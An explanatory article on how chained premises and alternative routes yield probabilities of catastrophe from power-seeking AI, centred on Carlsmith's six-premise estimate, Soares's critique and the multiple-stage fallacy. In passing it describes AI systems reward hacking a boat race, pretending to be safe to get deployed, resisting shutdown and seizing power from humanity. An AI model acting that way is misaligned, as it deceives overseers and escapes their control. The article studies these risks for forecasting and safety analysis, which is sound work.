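# Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments about the risk from power-seeking AI

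## How premise chains and alternative routes yield a probability

Power-seeking AI means AI systems that gain and keep power over people in ways nobody intended. To estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future this way, some people list the things that would all have to happen, multiply their probabilities and get a small number. Others reply that the number should be large, because disaster can happen in many ways and avoiding it requires many things to go right.

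The best-known exchange dates from 2021. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chained six premises together to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he assigned 77% to a three-premise version of the same argument and worried that Carlsmith's result depended on "which side gets the conjunctions". Both men use the same rules of probability, which explain only part of the gap between their estimates.

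### Multiplying along a chain

A conjunction is a claim that several things all hold, and a disjunction is a claim that at least one of them does. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual on working out how machines fail, uses the example of someone driving to the office who has to be there by 9:00. Suppose that being on time requires the car to start, the road to be clear and a parking space to be free. Being on time is then a conjunction, while being late is a disjunction because any one of the three going wrong is enough to cause it.

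How likely the road is to be clear, taken by itself, may differ from how likely it is once we know that the car has started. The latter is a conditional probability, P(B given A): among the mornings on which A holds, the share on which B holds as well. In symbols, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiply both sides by P(A), bring in a third event the same way, and the result is the chain rule:

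P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose the car starts on 95% of mornings, the road is clear on 90% of the mornings when the car starts, and there is a parking space on 80% of the mornings when both of those hold. The probability that all three hold and the driver is on time is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68.4%. The driver is therefore late almost one day in three, even though each condition is likely to hold. Adding another condition can only lower the product or leave it unchanged, since no probability exceeds 1.

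The chain rule does not assume that the events are independent. The conditional factors account for any dependence between them, and people tend to make mistakes with these factors. Suppose one morning in ten is icy. On icy mornings the car starts half the time and the road is never clear; on all other mornings the car always starts and the road is clear 95% of the time. Overall, the road is clear on 85.5% of mornings. But a car that has started is evidence against ice, so the road is clear on 90% of the mornings when the car starts, as above. Multiplying the 95% chance that the car starts by 85.5% instead of 90% gives 81.2% for "car starts and road clear", when the true answer is 85.5%. The ice is a common cause, a single fact that makes several failures more likely to occur together. The error is small with two steps, but it can recur at every step of a longer chain.

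The list may also be incomplete. A flat tyre halfway makes the driver late even if the car started, the road was clear and a space was waiting, so 68.4% is an upper limit on the chance of being on time. In a conjunctive argument about AI (a premise chain, in which the conclusion follows only if every premise holds), the product can be too high or too low. If catastrophe requires every premise but might not happen even when all of them are true, the product is an upper limit on the risk. It is a lower limit if the premises together guarantee catastrophe but catastrophe could also happen without one of them.

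### At least one of several routes

A disjunctive argument reaches its conclusion if at least one of several routes occurs, a route here being one way in which power-seeking AI could bring about catastrophe. The easiest way to calculate its probability is to work out the chance that nothing on the list happens and subtract:

P(at least one) = 1 − P(none)

The driver's chance of being late is therefore 1 − 0.684, or 31.6%. "No route occurs" is a conjunction (the first route does not occur, the second does not occur, and so on), so calculating its probability also requires the chain rule, with conditional factors.

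How much the routes add up to depends heavily on how they relate to each other. Events are mutually exclusive if no two of them can happen together. They are independent if learning that some have happened tells you nothing about the rest, so that P(B given A) is simply P(B). They are correlated if it does tell you something, and positively correlated if one makes another more likely. People sometimes run "exclusive" and "independent" together, but exclusive events are about as dependent as events can be, since one of them happening rules out the others. Here is what becomes of three events with a 20% chance each:

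| How the three events relate | At least one happens | All three happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutually exclusive | 60% | 0% |
| Independent | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Always occur together | 20% | 20% |

The three individual probabilities are the same in every row, but the chance of at least one event varies threefold. Positive correlation makes "all of them" more likely and "at least one" less likely. So a forecaster who treats positively correlated items as independent will underestimate the risk when using a premise chain and overestimate it when using a list of routes. The same mistake makes survival look too unlikely if the list consists of survival conditions, meaning things that must go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe.

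Engineers have long had to account for failures that share a cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues analyze a sealed container for bringing samples back to Earth, whose probability of failure must be at most 1 in 10 million. A single rubber ring fails about 1 time in 1,000. If three rings failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a billion, which is a hundred times better than required. But if a tenth of ring failures have a cause that would make all three fail at once, such as low temperature, the probability of losing the seal rises to 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher than allowed. A third ring of the same kind hardly reduces that risk, so their redesign uses different kinds of seal.

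When failure probabilities are tiny, analysts often add them, because overlaps hardly matter. Stamatelatos and colleagues add the probabilities of seven combinations of faults that could keep a rocket thruster firing after the command to stop, and get about 2 in 10,000. The probabilities in the AI debate are far too large for this shortcut. Five routes at 30% each would add up to 150%, while the complement rule gives 83% if the routes are independent, and less if they tend to occur together.

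### One event, two forms

De Morgan's law connects the two kinds of list. If A, B and C do not all hold, then at least one of them fails, and if it is false that at least one holds, then all of them fail.

If catastrophe happens exactly when three premises are all true, then humanity survives exactly when at least one of them is false. These two statements are equivalent, so they give the same probabilities. If the premises have conditional probabilities of 50%, 50% and 40%, the probability of catastrophe is 10% and the probability of survival is 90%. NASA's analysts routinely switch between the two forms. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, and convert it into a success tree, which shows what would prevent that failure.

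In practice they mostly prefer the fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that people agree more readily on what counts as failure (the aircraft crashed) than on what counts as success, and that, for practical purposes, a system usually has more ways to succeed than to fail. Soares believes roughly the reverse about humanity and advanced AI. Stamatelatos and colleagues were writing about machines designed to work, so their remark gives little reason to think Soares is wrong. It does show that the balance between ways to succeed and ways to fail depends on the system, not on logic.

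The choice of form is even freer than De Morgan's law suggests, because logic allows us to write any event as either a conjunction or a disjunction. A commenter on the forum post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the question a false dichotomy for this reason. Suppose, in the late driver example, that it rains on half of all mornings, with no effect on the traffic. "Late" is equivalent to the disjunction "late in the rain, or late in the dry" and to the conjunction "late or raining, and late or dry". The first part of the conjunction has a probability of 65.8% and the second has a probability of 48% given the first, so their product is the 31.6% we started with. Rewriting the event this way adds no information about the driver's commute. The post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* makes a similar point with probabilities close to 1. If ten conditions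 must all hold, at 99% each, the conclusion is still about 90% likely, so it is a mistake to call something improbable merely because it is a conjunction.

The dispute is still about the world, not just notation. De Morgan's law turns a conjunctive account of catastrophe into a disjunctive account of survival, but Soares thinks survival is conjunctive, which is a different claim and calls for a different list. A forecaster with no idea what to think might assign every item a conditional probability of 50%. Six premises for catastrophe would then give a risk of 1.6%, while six conditions for survival would give a risk of 98.4%. Restating either argument in the other form would not change its result, so at least one of the lists, or its probabilities, must be wrong. Finding the error requires asking whether each item is necessary and how likely it is given the others.

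Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that early in the Apollo project, someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and safely back. The result was unacceptably low, and it put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Of the seven crews that later set out to land on the moon, six did so and all seven came home. This doesn't show that the estimate was bad when it was made, because the engineers went on improving the spacecraft, and Stamatelatos and colleagues give neither the figure nor the method. Still, the episode is a reminder that a long list of conditions can mislead, whether they are things that must go right or things that must go wrong.

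Serious models usually mix the two forms. The EA Forum topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith and Soares as contrasting examples. It describes both kinds of model as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if either A and B are both true or C is true. A full NASA risk assessment also combines the two forms. Each accident sequence is a conjunction (a fire starts, one system fails given the fire, another works or fails given both), and the analysts then join the sequences in one large disjunction. An assessment of the Space Shuttle can include tens of thousands of sequences.

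*AI doom is not only disjunctive* estimates the risk that a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas) ends in disaster. For that to happen, four things must be true: the system has goals that give it an incentive to take over, the developers fail to align it with what people want, it gets access to real-world resources, and it is powerful enough to succeed. Multiplying their conditional probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80% gives a 5.25% risk from the first project. The post puts the risk over all the projects that might ever follow at about 25%.

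These numbers are off-the-cuff. If every project independently carried the same 5.25% risk, six projects would bring the total above 25%, and thirteen would bring it above 50%. The post predicts a very large number of projects but still puts the total at about 25%, because their outcomes are highly correlated and because alignment and monitoring should improve with practice. Disagreements with that total would mostly be about the correlation and the rate of improvement, which can't be settled by calling the argument conjunctive or disjunctive.

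### Instrumental convergence

The usual reason for the premise that AI systems would seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and resources help with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals would tend to seek them. Bostrom (2012) gives the standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will*. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants as a means. He argues that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that these instrumental goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". One of them is staying in existence, since a system built to make paperclips will usually make more of them if it keeps running.

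That statement hardly mentions power. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that later writers brought it in, and that many of the original examples (survival, resources, information) fit under it. He tests the idea mathematically by asking what a rational agent with randomly drawn goals would do, and finds an element of truth in it. The idea may not predict very much, however, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about what the agent wants. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

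Weak convergence is the claim that AI systems with many different goals have at least a slight tendency to seek power. Strong convergence is the claim that a wide range of AI systems would probably seek so much power that they would disempower humanity if they succeeded.

The distinction draws on *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which also notes that the leading arguments for two of Carlsmith's premises appeal to convergence. These premises are that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and that some misaligned systems will seek power in damaging ways. Convergence therefore plays the same role for these premises as the weather did for the car and the road. If alignment turns out to be hard, that is some evidence that convergence holds, so the probability of power-seeking given hard alignment should be higher than its unconditional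 probability. Someone who comes to doubt convergence has to lower both factors in the chain.

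## Nate Silver's six stages for Trump and the multiple-stage fallacy

Critics often say that long chains of premises involve the multiple-stage fallacy, which means reaching a very low probability by splitting an event into stages and giving each stage too low a conditional probability. The standard example is from August 2015, when Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump won the following year.

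### Six stages at even odds

Trump was ahead in the polls when Silver explained why that lead probably wouldn't be enough. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through. The reference page *Multiple stage fallacy* gives them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Peter Bruce explains in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* that voters would start to focus on a candidate's strengths and weaknesses during heightened scrutiny, and that party leaders might do all they could to stop Trump in the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Half to the sixth power is 1.6%, or about 2%.

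By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Giving him 50% at each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance overall. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chances at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out this gap in a Facebook post that month and gave the fallacy its present name.

By then Silver had moved away from his own six-stage calculation. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's list of his published odds for Trump: 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by early January, so at least four stages remained, and even odds at each of four stages would have given 6%.

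Trump's victory is weak evidence about the original estimate, because things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. His win was six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% forecast, which favors the higher number but doesn't settle the question. Silver still concluded that he had made a real mistake. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he thought most of the problem may have been that his early forecasts were "educated guesses" and not the output of a statistical model. He also warned against overcorrecting after one surprise. In the 2012 race he had criticized experts for being too sure that Herman Cain would lose, and Cain dropped out a month later. Silver thought he had over-learned that lesson by the time Trump ran.

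In hindsight, Silver put the right starting probability at 10% to 12%, a figure discussed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). Six stages at 70% each give 11.8%. Raising the probability of each stage from 50% to 70% is therefore enough to get from the forecast that embarrassed Silver to the one he later thought reasonable, and few readers would have objected to either per-stage probability at the time.

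### Yudkowsky's three faults

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't update enough on the earlier stages. The probability for stage five should assume that Trump has already won stages one to four, in which case he is probably a stronger candidate than he looked in August 2015. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver, who certainly knew this rule, pictured the spring of 2016 using his existing beliefs about Trump. He thinks even someone who tries to condition properly will tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than living through one.

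A made-up model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August there is a one-in-five chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 90%, and a four-in-five chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with probability 40%. Taken by itself, every stage has a probability of 50%, as in Silver's list. But each success is evidence that Trump is strong, so the conditional probabilities climb from 50% to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. Their product is 11%, seven times Silver's figure, and the chance of passing the last two stages after the first four is 72%. A single common cause is therefore enough to roughly reproduce the markets' 74% and Silver's later estimate of 10% to 12%, although the numbers were chosen to do so and other models would fit as well.

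Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, also blame dependence between the stages, and they add a consistency check. All seventeen candidates had to gain attention, survive scrutiny, do well in the early states and so on. If each had a 2% chance, the chances would add up to only 34%, when they should add up to 100% because somebody had to win. Silver could have answered that the stages were harder for Trump than for his rivals, which weakens the check, but he would then have to say which rivals accounted for the missing 66%.

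The next fault Yudkowsky lists is ignoring other ways of reaching the outcome. This disjunctive complaint is the closest to Soares's view of AI risk, but Yudkowsky says it "doesn't appear to have played a critical role" in Silver's forecast. *Multiple stage fallacy* qualifies this a little, pointing out that Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth. But deleting the sixth stage only raises the estimate from 1.6% to 3.1%. One could equally call this a failure of conditioning, because a candidate with a majority of the delegates is very likely to survive the convention. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam press the disjunctive point harder, doubting that losing any one stage would have ended Trump's campaign, but they don't estimate how much difference that makes.

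Silver's forecast, the best-known example of the multiple-stage fallacy, is mostly a case of giving the stages probabilities that were too low. It is a reason to check the conditional probabilities in Carlsmith's chain carefully. It gives almost no support to the separate claim that AI catastrophe can happen in many ways that the chain leaves out, and anyone making that claim has to name them.

The remaining fault is a preference for middling probabilities. To match the markets in March, a forecaster had to give Trump about a 90% chance of getting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Yudkowsky notes that these numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them, especially to readers who have learned that people's 90% predictions often fail. But someone who refuses to go above 90% for any stage will end up at most at about 12% after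 twenty stages, whatever the subject, so a motivated skeptic can lower the estimate just by adding stages. Someone who stays near 50% will get about 1 in 2^n from n stages, a formula Soares later used against Carlsmith.

One commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that people are usually overconfident, so worrying about underconfidence gets things backwards. But underconfidence about each stage can produce overconfidence about the outcome, because the stage probabilities are multiplied. Silver's modest-looking 50% per stage became odds of more than 60 to 1 against the eventual nominee.

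### The case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky ended his post by advising people never to reason this way, and he cited a blog post by Jeff Kaufman as a worse example than Silver's. Kaufman's post was about cryonics, which means freezing people when they die in the hope that future technology can revive them. He had listed about thirty things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

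Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered each charge. He said his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics organization would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had left out alternative routes because he thought only one was worth counting. He gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. He also said he was not a motivated skeptic, because he had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

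Kaufman conceded two points. The first version of his list had so many entries for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons, and he had cut these down in a follow-up. He also agreed that it is very hard to put yourself in the position of someone who has watched A, B and C happen, and he took this as a reason to trust such estimates less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how the problem might affect cryonics. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to develop revival technology. Adjusting thirty probabilities for every explanation of this kind is very hard, and Kaufman probably didn't manage it fully.

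Kaufman's best evidence for the method in general is the conversion funnel. To predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy, a business can estimate the share who click, the share of those who sign up, and the share of those who then pay. He reports that multiplying these rates works fairly well, and much better than guessing the total directly. But funnels suit the method unusually well. Each rate covers only people who passed the previous step, so it is already conditional and nobody has to imagine that step having happened. A business can also measure the rates repeatedly, whereas nobody can measure how often AI systems seek power in worlds where alignment turned out to be hard.

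Another commenter quoted someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a research program that tested volunteers' forecasts of world events. This person said that the top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time", and did not recall anyone finding the practice inaccurate. This recollection is second-hand, and it doesn't show how accurate forecasts were when six stages multiplied to a very low probability. But it does make Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method look too strong.

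The chain rule itself is not in dispute. One commenter complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" obscures this, since it could refer to the mere use of stages, which isn't fallacious, as well as to the particular mistakes Yudkowsky lists. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, because two cases (one of them about cryonics, whose outcome is still unknown) can't show that it usually goes wrong.

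### How people misjudge compound events

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the right answer is known. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe three kinds of bet that she used, all involving a bag of red and white marbles, with each marble going back into the bag after the draw:

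| To win, draw red | Red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| once, in a single try | 50% | 50% |
| seven times in a row | 90% | 48% |
| at least once in seven tries | 10% | 52% |

Most people preferred the bet on seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least once in seven. They picked the worse bet both times. The chances of winning differ by only two percentage points in each pair, so these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

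Tversky and Kahneman argue that people overestimate conjunctions and underestimate disjunctions because they anchor on the probability of a single draw (90% or 10%) and don't adjust far enough. The two errors are the same mistake, because drawing no red in seven tries from the bag with 10% red has the same 48% probability as drawing red all seven times from the bag with 90% red. Someone who overestimates the chance of seven reds from the second bag should therefore underestimate the chance of at least one red from the first.

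In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), 41 students in Basel watched marbles come out of four boxes and then estimated the chance of getting a particular pair of colors from two of the boxes. Students working from memory overestimated these conjunctions by 20 percentage points on average, while students who could see their own earlier estimates for the single boxes overestimated by 8. Many seemed to average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. For events with probabilities of 50% and 80%, an average that puts 80% of the weight on the lower number gives 56%, but the correct answer is 40%.

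People can overestimate conjunctions and still get too low a figure when they multiply stages, as Yudkowsky claims. Bar-Hillel's subjects judged the whole event by feel, while Silver and Kaufman estimated each part and multiplied. Multiplying avoids errors in combining the estimates but keeps any errors in the estimates themselves, and people do seem to pull those towards the middle. In an earlier experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, 29 students gave an average of about 83% for boxes in which 95% of the marbles were of the color in question. Over six stages, an error of that size would lower the estimated chance of all succeeding from 74% to 33%.

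The same pull also raises low estimates, which inflates the combined probability of a list of routes. The same students gave 32% on average for a box whose true share was 20%. Six independent routes at 20% give a 74% chance that at least one occurs, and at 32% they give 90%. This is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone reaches a very high probability by listing many routes and overestimating each one. *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* (Abel, Schulz and Nelson, 2025) reports a similar reluctance to give estimates near zero. Its 162 participants estimated the chances of various three-ball draws from a jar of 90 blue and 10 yellow balls, and overestimated every combination except three blues, the most likely one.

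The bias that Bar-Hillel found can therefore push estimates of AI risk either up or down. A person who judges Carlsmith's six premises by feel may find the whole story more likely than the parts allow, which is a reason to write down the factors and multiply. A person who judges by feel whether humanity will meet a long list of survival conditions may be too hopeful for the same reason, and may also underrate the chance that at least one of many routes leads to catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman's everyday example of a conjunctive case is the development of a new product, which needs every step to succeed, and their disjunctive example is a nuclear reactor, which malfunctions if any essential component fails. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about which of the two the arrival of advanced AI resembles, so the experiments can't settle the question.

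## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Carlsmith's chain of premises ends in one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems and those systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith (2021) chose that date in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, but it doesn't have to outperform them at everything. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and its model of the world is accurate enough to predict how power over people would help it.

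### The premises and their product

Each probability in the second column assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | All premises so far | Chain first breaks here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
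| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. An existential catastrophe here means, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of humanity's possible futures.

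The last column, calculated from Carlsmith's numbers, shows how much of the other 95% comes from each premise failing. The largest part, 35 points, is the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Another 31 points come from the possibility that safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones. Premises 4 to 6, which cover what happens once dangerous systems are in use, account for only about 16 points, mainly because one of the first three premises has usually already failed.

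Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility is his own forecast, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He doesn't argue for it, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He gives 80% to strong incentives because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks and might emerge as byproducts of making AI more sophisticated. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do the same work.

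On premise 3, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any physically possible circumstances. He finds the practical difficulty much harder to judge, because a real system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and developers can limit both those circumstances and the system's abilities. Training hard against visible power-seeking might also help a lot. A dangerous system has to look good enough to deploy, which it might do by pretending to be safe or by being so profitable that a company accepts the risk. He gives the premise a probability of 40%.

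If dangerous systems are both easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use, Carlsmith thinks they are fairly likely to cause a trillion dollars of damage. He puts the probability at only 65% because he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid losses on that scale. He gives 40% to the next step, from that much damage to total loss of human control. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from total loss of control, and people might respond to such a disaster with bans, recalls or international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He says he hadn't thought very much about the 95% he gives premise 6.

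### Where instrumental convergence comes in

Instrumental convergence affects the estimate through premises 3 and 4, because both are about seeking power rather than bad behavior in general. The table doesn't list it as a separate premise.

AI systems often pursue something other than what their designers wanted. Carlsmith describes a program that was supposed to finish a boat race but got rewards for hitting green blocks along the way, so it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A more capable system with a faulty objective could do real harm without threatening humanity's future. Another of his examples is a system that controls an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. The system would be much more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted being taken off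 the grid.

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence covers this extra step. He argues that if an APS system isn't fully aligned, and some of its bad behavior comes from strategic planning towards a faulty objective, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. His reason is that power would help with almost any objective.

Without that thesis, the argument for premise 3 no longer connects faulty objectives, which are common, to power-seeking. Systems might still seek power for other reasons, for example because training rewarded them for gaining it until they wanted it for its own sake. But 40% would be hard to defend on those grounds alone.

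Premise 4 would lose a different kind of support. It assumes premise 3, and therefore that dangerous systems are relatively easy to build, but it also requires their power-seeking to be serious enough to do a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's definition of unintended power-seeking includes minor cases, such as a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions. Weak convergence, a slight tendency to seek power, might therefore be enough for premise 3. It gives much less support to premise 4 unless many small grabs for power add up, and still less to premise 5, which requires humanity to lose power altogether.

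Carlsmith doesn't say how far his numbers would fall without convergence. If the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 were each halved, the product would drop to 1.3%.

His evidence for the thesis includes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The agents got rewards only for hiding or finding, yet they learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps. This shows that AI systems can learn that resources are useful without being told. The experiment is weak evidence about premise 4, because the environment was very simple and nobody was trying to train the agents not to seize resources.

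An obvious objection is that most people don't seem to crave power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This is a good defense of the claim that some tendency to seek power exists. It also means that the strength of the tendency depends on how easily a system could get power and on what else it cares about, and we can't infer either from convergence alone. Carlsmith calls the thesis an empirical claim and allows that training might produce planners that never consider grabbing power. He says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

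### Cautions about the method

Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky and Kaufman on the multiple-stage fallacy. He lists three possible biases in a many-step argument, which match Yudkowsky's three complaints about Silver: updating too little on the earlier premises, avoiding very high probabilities, and overlooking ways for the conclusion to be true when some premises are false. All three would tend to make his 5% estimate too low.

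Carlsmith multiplied the premises' probabilities anyway, because short arguments can also be biased. Someone who uses two premises, or just guesses the overall probability, can easily overlook how many separate things have to happen. A flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do depend on many conditions.

Carlsmith agrees that catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy a dangerous one even though deploying it didn't look attractive. Systems that don't qualify as APS might also seek power. He therefore calls the product of the six probabilities a lower bound on the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which is correct if those probabilities are right.

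For these other scenarios he would add "maybe" a percentage point or two, bringing the total to 6% or 7%. The six premises would then cover about 70% to 85% of the risk. A critic who thinks the other scenarios matter a great deal has to argue that they add far more than two points. The total still excludes disasters that don't center on AI systems seeking power, such as AI that gives the wrong people control.

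Carlsmith has two further doubts that suggest a lower number. He feels that detailed visions of the future like this one generally turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. He says he tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but only hazily.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his result is unstable. Low-end and high-end estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Multiplying six probabilities easily produces such a wide range. If all six were equal, 46% each would give about 1%, 61% about 5%, and 86% about 40%. When he drew each premise's probability at random from a range of plausible values, the spread was narrower because high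 and low draws partly cancel out. But he pointed out that this method misses some correlations. Someone who is too optimistic about premise 3 is probably too optimistic about premises 4 and 5 as well, and then the errors compound.

### The three-premise version

Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises to see whether the number of premises was distorting his estimate. He assigned 65% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, and 20% to the dangerous ones then disempowering humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is 4.55%, which again rounds to 5%.

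The 35% replaces the longer version's 40% because it is not conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems. He thinks a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive without those incentives. The two figures imply that he gave premise 3 a 15% chance if premise 2 is false, since 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15% = 35%.

The shorter version should give a slightly higher total. Its three premises are true whenever all six original ones are, so the product of their probabilities should be at least 5.1%. The difference is far too small to matter with estimates this rough.

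The close match between the totals is a weak check, however, because Carlsmith was trying to keep his probabilities consistent. He admits that the exercise does little to remove bias, since he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also reversed the argument, listing ways for things to go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A better test would be to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one. Soares's 77% also comes from three premises, so the length of Carlsmith's list can't by itself explain why the two disagree.

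### If the first two premises come true

Suppose it turns out that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. Premises 1 and 2 then have a probability of 100%. With the other numbers unchanged, the product is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or 9.9%.

The estimate has nearly doubled, although nobody has learned anything new about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 was already conditional on premises 1 and 2, so finding out that they are true gives no reason to change it. The same goes for the later factors. By the chain rule, P(all six given 1 and 2) = P(all six) / P(1 and 2), which is 5.14% divided by 52%.

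In an essay from May 2023, Carlsmith explains this kind of increase with an example he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. You expect to see a sign after a mile if there is no waterfall. If no sign appears, your risk rises to 10%, as you knew it would. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers likewise implied a 52% chance that the first two premises would come true, raising his estimate to 9.9%, and a 48% chance that at least one would fail, reducing the risk from this chain to zero.

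A critic could accept all of this and still want to raise the probabilities of the later premises. One reason is that anyone who learns that APS systems are feasible will also learn when they arrived and what they are like. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 covers all arrival dates up to 2070, and he remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and the 40% averages 50% for early arrival and 30% for late. Learning that the systems arrived early would then raise the product to about 12%, and learning that they arrived late would lower it to about 7%. Years of experience with well-behaved systems could lower it further, so these updates can go in either direction.

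The critic's other reason is that the 40% may never have been a proper conditional probability. In 2021 Carlsmith had to imagine a world with APS systems, and he may have updated too little on it, as Yudkowsky suspects Silver did for the later stages of Trump's campaign. If Carlsmith made this mistake, the probabilities for premises 3, 4 and 5 might need to be about 50%, 80% and 55%. The risk given premises 1 and 2 would then be 21%, and the original estimate should have been 10.9%. But the critic has to show that Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allowed for too little correlation, not just that the premises are correlated.

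### Later estimates

Carlsmith later agreed that his original number was too low. In May 2022 he added a note to the 2021 report putting the risk by 2070 at more than 10%. The note doesn't include revised probabilities for the six premises.

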